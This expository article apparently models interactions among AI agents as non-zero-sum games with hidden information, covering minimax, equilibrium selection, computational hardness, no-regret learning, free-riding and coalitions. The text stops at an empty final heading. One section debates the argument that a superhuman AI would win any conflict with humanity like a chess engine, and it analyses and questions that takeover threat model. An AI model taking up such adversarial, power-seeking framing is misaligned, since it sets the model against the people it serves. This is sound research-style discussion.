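# Non-zero-sum games with hidden information as models of how AI systems interact

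## What the models describe, and why two-player zero-sum games became the default picture

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that such interactions can produce outcomes that none of the participants intended. Economists adopted the theory first, followed by political scientists and biologists, and computer scientists now use it to analyse programs that trade against each other, share servers, edit the same code or negotiate for different clients. The interests of these programs usually partly overlap and partly conflict, there are often more than two of them, and each has information that the others lack. Game theorists model situations like these as non-zero-sum games with hidden information. The best-known successes of game-playing AI, in chess, Go and two-player poker,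 are in a much narrower class, two-player zero-sum games, which has shaped much of what people expect when AI systems come into conflict.

### The parts of a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, actions, information and payoffs. The players are the people, firms or programs that make the choices. Each player has a set of actions and knows something about the situation when it picks one. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. For a software agent, it usually represents something its owner cares about, such as money earned or jobs finished on time. A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation it might face.

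Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different clients and send jobs to the same server. Each tags its job "normal" or "urgent" without seeing the other's tag. The server runs urgent jobs first, but it loses time sorting them out when both are urgent.

| | B: normal | B: urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **A: normal** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A: urgent** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. In the top left cell, both agents choose "normal", both jobs finish in reasonable time, and each agent gets 3. In the top right, B jumps the queue and gets 4, while A waits and gets 1. The bottom left is the same with the roles reversed. In the bottom right, both choose "urgent", so neither gains a place, the server wastes time, and each gets 2.

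A does better with "urgent" whatever B chooses: 4 instead of 3 if B chooses "normal", and 2 instead of 1 if B chooses "urgent". The same holds for B. Both choosing "urgent" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. If both switched to "normal", each would get 3 instead of 2. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, but an agent that switches alone drops to 1. The table has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) describes that game using prison terms: one year each if both suspects deny the crime, five each if both confess, and, if only one confesses, ten for the one who denies while the other goes free.

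Under that definition, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, even if both could gain by changing together. Brice describes a game in which two players can sign a document, one after the other, and both earn money only if both sign. Both signing is a Nash equilibrium. So is a pair of strategies under which neither ever signs, because one signature earns nothing. Two purchasing agents could stay in that second equilibrium indefinitely and never sign a profitable contract. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a broad class of games played over many steps always has an equilibrium, but may have several.

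Some games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single action. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) uses the textbook game of matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and player 1 takes both coins if they match while player 2 takes both if they differ. If player 2 shows heads with probability *q*, player 1 can expect to gain 2*q* − 1 coins by showing heads and 1 − 2*q* by showing tails. Unless *q* is one half, player 1 will always choose the side with the larger expected gain, which gives player 2 a reason to change. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability. A strategy that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. A security agent that can inspect only one of two servers at a time needs a mixed strategy, because an intruding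 agent could exploit any fixed routine.

### Opposed interests, many players, hidden facts

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. With two players, one's gain is therefore the other's loss. The same is true of two trading bots that must exchange a fixed position and can negotiate only the price, since every dollar more for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The shared queue is a non-zero-sum game, or "general-sum" in technical papers. The payoffs in its four cells add up to 6, 5, 5 and 4, so some outcomes are better than others for the pair as a whole.

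Non-zero-sum games cover a wide range of situations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts encounters between AI agents by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed, and calls the overlapping group mixed-motive. It warns against confusing identical objectives with symmetric ones. Two agents competing for the only free slot on a server have symmetric objectives, but not identical ones, because each is trying to get the slot for itself.

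How many players a game has is separate from whether it is zero-sum. A game with three or more players is called an *n*-player game; one example is a job queue that serves the agents of a dozen firms. Such games can be zero-sum too, and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies programs that play zero-sum games of this kind. But with more than two players, one player's gain need not be a loss for every other player. If three agents divide a fixed budget of computing time, two of them can both gain by leaving less for the third. The number of players is easily confused with whether the game is zero-sum. Poker is zero-sum at a table of any size, as long as the house takes no cut, because every chip one player wins comes from another. But Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, lists it as non-zero-sum, apparently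 because several people play it and may collude.

Hidden information comes in two forms. A player has imperfect information when it must choose without seeing everything that has happened in the game so far, as when two bidding agents submit sealed bids without seeing each other's. Chess players, by contrast, both see the whole board. A player has incomplete information when it does not know another player's payoffs, abilities or options, as when a bidding agent cannot tell how much the item is worth to its rival's client. Game theorists turn incomplete information into imperfect information by assuming that chance assigns each player a type, meaning its private characteristics, before play begins, and that the other players do not see it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's online course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* points out that even agents whose final goals almost coincide can still interact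 as if their motives were mixed when some of them know things the others don't.

### Chess, Go and the more capable player

According to Plaat, the first class of games that AI researchers tried was two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. The field's most public successes also came from these games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, by four games to one. Specialists had thought that even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. Programs later beat strong professionals at heads-up (two-player) poker, which is also zero-sum but has imperfect information because each player's cards are hidden from the other.

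Two-player zero-sum games became the default largely because they are convenient to study. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) notes that they are unusually tractable: a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently, and equilibrium play guarantees a player a certain result against any opponent. Using keywords as a rough guide to each paper's subject, it also found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) still calls two-player zero-sum games the most studied type of extensive-form games (those with sequential moves).

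Apart from the luck of the cards, skill decides who wins a two-player zero-sum game. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the players cannot threaten each other with an outcome that hurts both, and they have nothing to agree on. Each can only try to find better moves than the opponent. These games make it easy to expect that the more capable player will win in AI interactions generally. The essay *How To Become A Centaur* criticizes the long habit of telling the story of humans and machines as if it were a chess game, and therefore zero-sum.

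Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, deliberately compare such AI to a chess opponent. Their example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the smarter an AI system acting in the world is, the harder it will be to predict its steps and the easier it will be to predict that it will achieve its goal.

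### Phelps's objection

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions whether smarter animals generally dominate less intelligent ones: humans dominate chimpanzees, but chimpanzees do not dominate leopards and sometimes die in encounters with them. Steve Phelps challenged the analogy in a comment under the post. He writes that people in AI safety reach for two-player zero-sum games, where the smartest and most ruthless side prevails, although repeated non-zero-sum games are a better model of most real interactions. In a repeated game the same players meet again, so how one behaves today can change how the other treats it tomorrow. His example is chicken, in which each player most wants the other to give way, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. A less capable player can win by visibly binding itself not to give way. Phelps adds that reinforcement-learning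 agents are thought to seek power by expanding their options, whereas in a game like chicken having fewer can be an advantage.

His claim that most interactions are non-zero-sum has fair support. Dafoe and colleagues point to a classification of the simplest games, which have two players with two actions each. If each player strictly ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Only 6 of the 144 are pure conflict, because only one of the 24 possible rankings for one player exactly reverses the other's. Poole and Mackworth, in *Multiagent Framework*, a section of their AI textbook, give the everyday example of two neighbouring shops that compete for customers but both want a clean street. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds the same mixture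 among language-model agents inside one organisation, which depend on each other's work but compete for limited resources. However, the count of 144 covers possible payoff tables, not how often each kind of game occurs, and a rare kind could describe the encounters that matter most.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer in the same way. Their argument requires only one encounter in which a very capable system pursues something that people cannot live with. That encounter would be close to zero-sum even if most interactions, such as those between the shops, were not. Phelps's case therefore depends on his other claim, that a more capable agent need not win once interests overlap even a little. He supports this claim in his comment with an argument from one game, but reports no test of it. It is also unclear what "win" means here, since both agents in the queue game can end up with 2, and then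 neither has beaten the other.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of the book, raises different objections to the chess comparison. Chess players see the whole board, follow simple rules and start with equal forces, while a rogue AI would face hidden information, a messy world and opponents with far more resources. These objections would apply even in a zero-sum conflict, so they are independent of Phelps's. The objection about hidden information is the weakest, because programs have learned to win at heads-up poker without seeing their opponent's cards.

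### Where the zero-sum picture still fits

Some encounters between AI systems are close to zero-sum. An intruding agent and a defending agent fighting for control of one database have little to offer each other, and neither do two bots haggling over a trade that both must make. How close an encounter is to zero-sum depends on the available actions as well as the stakes. Dafoe and colleagues note that even opponents can gain a common interest once one of them can benefit the other at some loss to itself. If the intruder can sell the database back to its owner, both may prefer a payment to seeing the data destroyed, which would give them a reason to negotiate.

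A zero-sum model can also be useful where nobody is hostile. Brice's example is the controller of a hydroelectric dam, which must never allow a flood. The designer treats the weather as an opponent trying to cause one and looks for a strategy that prevents it. In Brice's simplified model, the controller must release water before the level becomes high, because one more rainfall would then be enough to cause a flood. A strategy that works against the worst possible opponent also works against any milder one, so the designer doesn't need a theory of what the other side wants. This helps anyone who deploys an agent among strangers' agents.

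This caution can lead to worse outcomes when the other agents are not enemies. In the queue game, an agent that prepares for the worst will choose "urgent", which guarantees it 2, over "normal", which guarantees only 1. If both agents do this, they get the lowest combined payoff in the game. Brice switches to games with many players when he moves from a single dam to the whole electricity grid, where the operator needs rules that stop any power company from profiting at a competitor's expense by running its turbines unasked. Research on pure conflict can still be useful in mixed-motive games. Dafoe and colleagues cite counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker programs that later improved play in such games.

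### What could show that a model fits

A game model of AI systems is a hypothesis, and four kinds of evidence bear on it. Theorems establish what follows if the players, information and payoffs are as the model assumes. They can expose a bad inference, such as applying a guarantee from chess to a job queue, but they cannot show whether two particular agents meet the assumptions. Programs trained to play games are a second kind of evidence. Researchers write the payoffs, so they can compare what a program learned with what the model predicts. The fit is partly built in, though, because a program trained to maximise a score is already close to the kind of player the theory assumes.

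Experiments with language models lack that convenience. The payoffs are usually only described in the prompt, and a model's choices may depend more on familiar examples in its training text, or on trained politeness, than on the points offered. In the informative experiments, researchers change the payoffs or the hidden facts and check whether behaviour changes in the direction predicted from the game. Reports on systems in use involve real stakes but no experimenter, so investigators have to reconstruct each system's goals and information afterwards, and more than one game will often fit the same events.

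## Theory: what two-player zero-sum games guarantee and other games do not

Most successful game-playing programs rely heavily on the minimax theorem, a result about two-player zero-sum games that may lose its power in other games (Li, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Strategic Reasoning over Complex Multiagent Systems*). Two-player zero-sum games have several guarantees that make it easier to build or train a player. Each can fail, even in very small games, once the players' interests overlap.

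### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for two-player zero-sum games in which both players have a finite number of actions. If player 1's payoff is *u*, player 2's is −*u*. If player 1 has to announce its mixed strategy first, player 2 will pick the reply that leaves player 1 with the least, so player 1 should announce the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, *a*. If player 2 has to announce first instead, it should choose the strategy that minimizes the payoff player 1 can get by replying optimally, and this minimum is *b*. Hearing player 2's strategy first cannot hurt player 1, so *b* is at least as large as *a*. Von Neumann proved that the two are equal, and game theorists call this number the value of the game.

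In matching pennies, player 1 wins a coin if the sides match and loses one if they differ. If each player must settle on one side, *a* is −1 because player 2 can show the opposite side once player 1 announces its choice, and *b* is +1 because player 1 can copy player 2's choice when player 2 announces first. Mixed strategies close this gap. If player 1 shows heads with probability *p*, it can expect 2*p* − 1 coins when player 2 shows heads and 1 − 2*p* when player 2 shows tails. One of these numbers is the negative of the other, so player 1's worst case is a loss unless *p* is one half, when both are zero. The same calculation for player 2 also gives zero, so the value of the game is zero.

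### Equilibria that can be mixed and matched

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The proof takes one line. If (*p*, *q*) and (*p′*, *q′*) are both equilibria, then

*u*(*p*, *q*) ≥ *u*(*p′*, *q*) ≥ *u*(*p′*, *q′*) ≥ *u*(*p*, *q′*) ≥ *u*(*p*, *q*).

Player 1 wants *u* to be high and *p* is its best reply to *q*, which gives the first inequality. Player 2 wants *u* to be low and *q′* is its best reply to *p′*, which gives the second. The other two follow in the same way. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. At (*p*, *q′*), player 1 therefore gets the most it can against *q′*, and player 2 holds it to the least that *p* allows. This makes (*p*, *q′*) an equilibrium too, so two engineers could separately compute strategies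 for opposing players, each from a different equilibrium, and the resulting pair would still be an equilibrium.

This fails when two delivery robots meet in a corridor. Each can keep to its own left or its own right. If both make the same choice, they pass and each gets 1. If not, they block each other and each gets 0. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each robot chooses a side at random with equal probability and gets only 1/2 on average. The equilibria therefore have different values, and a robot playing the "left" equilibrium will block one playing the "right" equilibrium. The problem of determining which equilibrium the players will reach is called equilibrium selection.

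Repeated play doesn't always solve the problem. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a similar game in which the players prefer different sides but mainly want to match. Each player always chooses the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. If they start on different sides, whenever one switches, the other does too at the same moment, so they never match.

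For this reason, Li asks what it would mean to call a program "strong" in a non-zero-sum game. A robot trained only among others that keep left performs perfectly with them but fails among those that keep right. Li suggests that agents might reasonably assume a common starting point if one company trained them all, as with self-driving cars from one manufacturer. That assumption is much less safe for agents that meet on the open internet.

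### A strategy that is safe against anyone

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy, which secures the best payoff a player can guarantee, called the value of the game. No opponent, however clever or irrational, can push the player below that value.

Suppose a security agent, the defender, can guard only one of two servers, X or Y, while an intruder attacks one of them. The defender loses 3 if X is attacked while unguarded, 1 if Y is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if the attacked server is guarded. If it guards X with probability ¾ and Y with probability ¼, it loses 3 × ¼ on average when the intruder attacks X and 1 × ¾ when the intruder attacks Y, so its expected loss is ¾ either way. The defender could publish these probabilities without increasing its expected loss, as long as the intruder cannot find out which server it is guarding at the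 moment. The drawback is that this strategy does not take advantage of a predictable intruder. If the intruder always attacks Y, the defender still loses ¾ on average, whereas a defender that noticed the habit could guard Y and lose nothing.

Suppose two agents maintain two halves of the same program, and each can either move its half to a new data format or stay with the old one. If both move, each gets 3. An agent that stays gets 2 whatever the other does, and an agent that moves alone gets 0 because its half stops working. Both moving is an equilibrium, but moving guarantees an agent only 0, while staying guarantees it 2. If one agent stays while the other moves, it gets 1 less than if both had moved, and its partner gets 3 less. In a two-player zero-sum game, a mistake can't hurt both players this way, because whatever one loses the other gains. Li concludes that in general-sum games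 a program may not be able to assume that the others are playing their part of an equilibrium, and may have to model what they believe.

### When information hurts its holder

Private information never hurts a player in a two-player zero-sum game, even if the opponent knows that the player has it. The player can ignore the information and keep its old strategy, which still guarantees the old value. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one of them searches the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both search the same place, each gets one half. With no information, each can expect one half. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, her expected payoff rises to three quarters. If both learn it, her payoff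 is one half again. Public information can hurt a player even in a zero-sum game, because it also reaches the opponent and may be more useful to him.

Mattsson and colleagues then construct a non-zero-sum game in which an informed AI lowers the payoff of the defender it is trying to help. The world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses action L or R. Neither can see the state. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

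| | Attacker: L | Attacker: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender: correct guess** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender: declines** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender: wrong guess** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, any guess is wrong half the time, so guessing gives the defender −4 on average if the attacker chooses L and −3 if he chooses R. Declining gives her 1 or 3, respectively, so she declines. The attacker foresees this and chooses R, which gives him 1 instead of 0 and gives the defender 3.

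Now add an AI that sees the state, can tell the defender privately, and wants her payoff to be as high as possible. A correct guess pays the defender 1 more than declining, whichever action the attacker chooses, so the AI will always tell her the state and she will always guess correctly. The attacker knows the AI is there, so he expects a correct guess and switches to L, which now pays him 1 instead of 0. The defender ends up with 2.

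She could still ignore the AI, but this no longer protects her, because the attacker expects her to use the information, and once he has chosen L she does better by using it. He gets 1 with or without the AI, so the only effect is that the defender's payoff falls by 1. This loss depends on the attacker knowing about the AI. If it were a secret, he would keep choosing R and the defender would get 4. Mattsson and colleagues connect the example to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that information can have negative value in strategic interactions.

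The damage is greater in a companion example in which the AI can speak only in public, but can prove what it says. The defender is strong or weak with equal probability, and the attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or none. If he doesn't know her type, a minor attack gives him the highest average payoff, and the defender gets 2. An AI that knows her type will reveal it when she is strong, because the attacker then doesn't attack and she gets 3. Silence therefore tells the attacker that she is weak. He responds with a major attack, which leaves her with −10, and her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

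Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce these effects, so the examples show that a helpful AI can do harm in this way but can't be used to estimate how often it would. The examples also assume that the attacker knows about the AI and that the AI cannot commit to staying silent. A company that deploys a security assistant could check whether both conditions hold in its case.

### Talk and commitment

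In a two-player zero-sum game the players have nothing useful to tell each other. If player 1 in matching pennies announces "I will show heads", player 2 has no reason to believe it, because anything player 1 gained from being believed would be player 2's loss. A robot in the corridor that sends the message "keeping left" has good reason to mean it, because it wants to pass as much as the other robot does. Cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly change the payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked, is then enough for the robots to choose an equilibrium.

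Committing first to a mixed strategy also gains a player nothing in a two-player zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, a player gets the value of the game whether it announces its strategy first or hears the other player's first. Committing to a single action can lower a player's payoff, as it does for the player who announces "heads". In the example with the private AI, by contrast, the defender would gain if she could visibly bind the AI to say nothing. The attacker would then go back to R, and the defender's payoff would rise from 2 to 3.

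### Computing an equilibrium

The defender of the two servers can find an equilibrium strategy by choosing the probability *p* of guarding X that minimises the expected loss *w*. An attack on X causes an average loss of 3(1 − *p*) and an attack on Y causes an average loss of *p*, so the conditions are 3(1 − *p*) ≤ *w* and *p* ≤ *w*. Both are linear, meaning they contain no squares or products of unknowns. Minimising a linear quantity under linear conditions is called linear programming, and computers have fast methods for it. Each further action of the intruder adds one condition, so the problem grows no faster than the payoff table. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) note in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* that linear programming also works for two-player zero-sum games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker, if the players remember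 everything they have seen and done.

Even with fast methods, some players lack the computing power to find an equilibrium. Mattsson and colleagues study such players when they turn to an AI for advice. They prove that in almost all two-player zero-sum games, anyone who has the defender's equilibrium strategy can work out the attacker's by solving linear equations. So if an AI publishes enough advice for the defender to always find her best strategy, it also helps an attacker with at least as much computing power find his. She can still guarantee herself the value of the game, but she loses whatever she was gaining from his mistakes.

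Outside two-player zero-sum games, no one knows a fast method that always finds a Nash equilibrium. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding one is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for games with only two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard example involves a vast collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given a point where one line begins, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the given line has to end somewhere, but the line may be too long for any computer to follow to its end. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem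 in the class. Most specialists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Approximating an equilibrium is still hard in general, and with more than two players it is often the only option. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) notes that a two-player game whose payoffs are all fractions has an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions, but with three or more players the probabilities may be irrational, so a computer cannot write them out in full.

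If no practical computation can find an equilibrium, there is little reason to expect large systems of AI agents to be at one, so Nash equilibrium may be a poor prediction of what they will do. But PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result, and agents might mostly meet easier games. The shared-queue game, for example, takes a few seconds to solve by hand, because "urgent" is better for each agent whatever the other does.

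### What independent learners reach

Many programs play repeatedly and favour the actions that would have done well so far, without ever computing an equilibrium. Game theorists judge such learners by their regret. A player's regret for an action is the average payoff it would have earned by always choosing that action, with the other players' choices unchanged, minus the average payoff it actually earned. A learner is called no-regret if its regret for every action shrinks to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. Regret matching is a simple rule that achieves this. In each round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret for that action, counting negative regret as zero.

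In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies of two such learners approach a Nash equilibrium, even though neither learner tries to find one. This happens because one player's earnings are the other's losses, so the actual earnings cancel when the two players' largest regrets are added. The sum is exactly the amount that the players together could gain if each deviated from its average strategy while the other kept to its own. If each has a regret of 0.01 after many rounds, these possible gains add up to 0.02, so the average strategies are very close to an equilibrium. Bai and colleagues use this fact to learn equilibria of games with hidden information through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. The guarantee applies to average play, and the learners' current choices may keep swinging back and forth.

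In other games the players' payoffs don't cancel, and low regret implies much less. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk discuss a game by Lloyd Shapley that amounts to rock-paper-scissors with ties scored as losses, so a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action one third of the time. A large class of no-regret learners either approaches this equilibrium or circles it indefinitely. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes a learning rule that leads to Nash equilibria in some games if both players adopt it, but the result doesn't extend to every game with a single equilibrium.

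No-regret learners always approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are defined using a coordinator that draws a combination of actions at random, from probabilities known to everyone, and plays it on the players' behalf. Before the draw, each player may opt out and use one fixed action instead, while the others stay in. The coordinator's probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by opting out. If the coordinator draws from the record of past rounds, a player's expected gain from opting out is its regret, so the record approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium as the regrets vanish. Bai and colleagues extend their methods to general-sum games with many players and hidden information, but for those games they prove convergence only to a version of this weaker equilibrium.

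It is weak enough to allow actions that no sensible player would choose. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example that can be adapted to the corridor. Suppose each robot can also sound an alarm as it keeps left or right, which doesn't affect who gets past but lowers its own payoff by 0.2. Keeping to a side silently is then better than keeping to it with the alarm, whatever the other robot does. Now suppose the coordinator tosses a coin and sends both robots left with alarms or both right with alarms. They always pass, and each gets 0.8. A robot that opts out and always keeps left silently will block the other robot half the time, so it can expect only 0.5. Neither robot gains by opting out, even though both always use actions that are worse than their silent versions. The example works as long as the alarm lowers the payoff by no more than 0.5.

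A correlated equilibrium excludes this pattern, because the coordinator privately recommends an action to each player, and each does best to obey after hearing its recommendation, if the others do. A robot told to keep left with its alarm on would switch the alarm off. But this protection can fail when the equilibrium is only approximate. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* that an approximate correlated equilibrium may consist entirely of actions that careful players would rule out by repeatedly discarding any action that is worse than some alternative against every action the other players have left. Excluding such cases requires an approximation error that shrinks exponentially with the number of actions, and learners that work from noisy experience rarely get that close.

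Low regret permits any coarse correlated equilibrium, but particular learning rules can do better. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a broad class of no-regret rules for two players eventually drops every action that is always worse than another. These rules also settle on Nash equilibria in several kinds of game, including those that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating such actions. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) similarly shows that if two learners favour the actions with the best past averages and their play settles down, neither ends up using an action that, given what the other does, is never better and sometimes worse than an alternative.

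Wang and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that standard no-regret algorithms are prone to end up with actions that several rounds of elimination would remove, and they designed new algorithms to avoid this. The two findings are compatible, since an action that disappears eventually may still be in use when training stops. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers a stricter standard, under which learners must also keep up with benchmarks that change over time, and finds that they can still end up at any coarse correlated equilibrium. Predicting what a group of learning agents will do therefore requires knowing their learning rules as well as the game.

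### The player with no moves

The guarantees of two-player zero-sum games depend on the number of players as well as on the zero-sum payoffs. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote the founding book of game theory together, showed that any game with *n* players becomes a zero-sum game with *n* + 1 players if one adds a dummy who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of everyone else's. In the shared-queue game, where agents A and B tag their jobs "normal" or "urgent", the dummy's payoff comes third:

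| | B: normal | B: urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **A: normal** | 3, 3, −6 | 1, 4, −5 |
| **A: urgent** | 4, 1, −5 | 2, 2, −4 |

Every cell now adds up to zero, but A's and B's payoffs have not changed. Both still do better with "urgent", and both could still gain by switching to "normal" together. *Solutions to "Algorithmic Game Theory"* (niplav, 2022) explains that the dummy cannot deviate and does not affect the others' payoffs, so the new game has the same equilibria as the old one, and they are just as hard to find. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is therefore at least as hard as finding one in any two-player game.

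The same trick turns every two-player counterexample into a three-player zero-sum game. The robots still block each other, and the well-meaning AI still lowers its defender's payoff by 1. So if we know only that an interaction between three or more agents is zero-sum, we can predict almost nothing about how it will go. Poker at a full table is zero-sum, but a player who uses an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to break even, because the others may deviate in ways that hurt that player and benefit one another.

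One family of many-player games keeps the computational guarantee. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player games with each of the others, and the player has to use the same action in all of them. *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, shows that if all the players' payoffs in such a game add up to zero, linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium, and coarse correlated equilibria collapse to Nash equilibria. The queue game with its dummy belongs to this family, because each "urgent" tag raises the dummy's payoff by 1 regardless of the other tag. The corridor game with a dummy does not, because the dummy's payoff depends on whether the two robots' choices match, and no sum of separate games with each robot can reproduce that.

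## Theory: how more players and hidden actions change incentives

Adding a player that can act usually changes what is best for the other players, even if the rules stay the same. The new player can free-ride on the others' work or offer one of them a better deal, and its presence makes it harder to tell who broke an agreement. A dummy player does not change the incentives because it has no choices to make.

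### Free-riding

Suppose *n* agents, each from a different firm, rely on a shared set of software tests. In each round, every agent has one unit of computing time, which it can keep or spend on maintaining the tests. Each unit spent saves the group 1.6 units of work, shared equally among the agents. Economists call this a public-goods game. An agent gets back 1.6/*n* units for each unit it contributes, so it would contribute if it were alone, but with two or more agents, each does better by keeping its unit.

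| | 2 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the giver on one unit | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Each agent's payoff if all contribute | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Each agent's payoff if none contributes | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff of a lone free-rider | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If every agent contributed fully, each one's payoff would rise by 0.6 in both groups. But contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.2 in the pair and by 0.8 in the group of eight, so a slight inclination to help might be enough to make an agent contribute in the pair but not in the larger group.

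The return falls because the agents split a fixed saving. If they maintained a security patch instead, each could use all of it without leaving less for the others. An agent that contributed a unit returning 0.8 to every user would lose only 0.2, whether there were two users or eight. With more users, the group would lose more when an agent kept a unit, but the agent's incentive to keep it would stay the same.

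A larger group, unlike a pair, can also benefit from a pact that only some of its members sign. If six of the eight agents maintain the tests, each of the six gets 1.6 × 6/8 = 1.2. Six agents could sign a binding pact that takes effect only if all six sign, so that each chooses between 1.2 with the pact and 1 without it. However, the two agents left out would get 2.2 each, so every agent would rather be left out, and the contest over who has to sign resembles a chicken game with many players.

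Without a pact, the agents could try to punish free-riders. In a pair, an agent can withhold its own unit in the next round, and the free-rider loses 0.8. Among eight, the free-rider loses only 0.2, and so does each of the six agents that did nothing wrong. A fine would affect only the free-rider and the agent that imposes it. Suppose any agent can give up 0.3 to take 0.9 from a free-rider. If the fine were certain, it would stop free-riding, since keeping a unit gains an agent only 0.8. But if the fine restores one contribution, the agent that imposed it gets back only 0.2 of the 0.3 it gave up, while the others gain the same 0.2 without giving up anything, so each agent would rather let another impose the fine.

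Baumann notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that enforcing norms often leads to this second-order free-riding problem. One solution is to have an outsider enforce them. Baumann added a "planning agent" that rewarded and penalized learning programs, and they learned to cooperate in simple games where they mostly failed to without it. In some games they kept cooperating after he switched the planning agent off, but in others they needed it permanently.

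### Alliances

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must divide 300 units of computing time by majority vote. The payoffs always add up to 300, so this is a zero-sum game. If A and B agree to take 150 each, C gets nothing. C can then offer B 200 and keep 100, which is better for both of them. That leaves A with nothing, so A can offer C 150 and keep 150. B then gets nothing and has a reason to propose another split.

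This can go on forever, because no division is safe. Call the three shares *x*, *y* and *z*. Any two agents have a majority and could take all 300 for themselves, so a division is safe only if every pair already has 300:

*x* + *y* ≥ 300, *y* + *z* ≥ 300, *x* + *z* ≥ 300.

Adding these conditions gives 2(*x* + *y* + *z*) ≥ 900, so the agents would need at least 450 units, but they have only 300. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on, and here it is empty. If two agents had to divide the 300 units by mutual consent, every division that used all the units would be in the core, because neither could gain without the other losing.

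The third agent therefore creates incentives that no two-player model contains. Each agent wants to be in the winning pair, so it has reason to demand less for its vote. An agent that demands 200 units is a worse partner than one that demands 100, however capable it is. Phelps claims that a more capable player need not win, and this gives the claim some support even in zero-sum games, provided they have at least three players.

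Since the payoffs alone don't settle the outcome, how three agents divide a resource depends heavily on who makes the proposals and what happens when one fails. Suppose chance picks an agent to propose a division, a failed vote leads to a new random pick, and delay doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. If the agents treat each other alike, each can expect 100 on average from starting again. The proposer therefore needs to offer 100 to only one other agent and keeps 200. If a failed vote instead ends the talks and leaves everyone with nothing, the proposer can keep almost all 300.

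### Repeated play and secret price cuts

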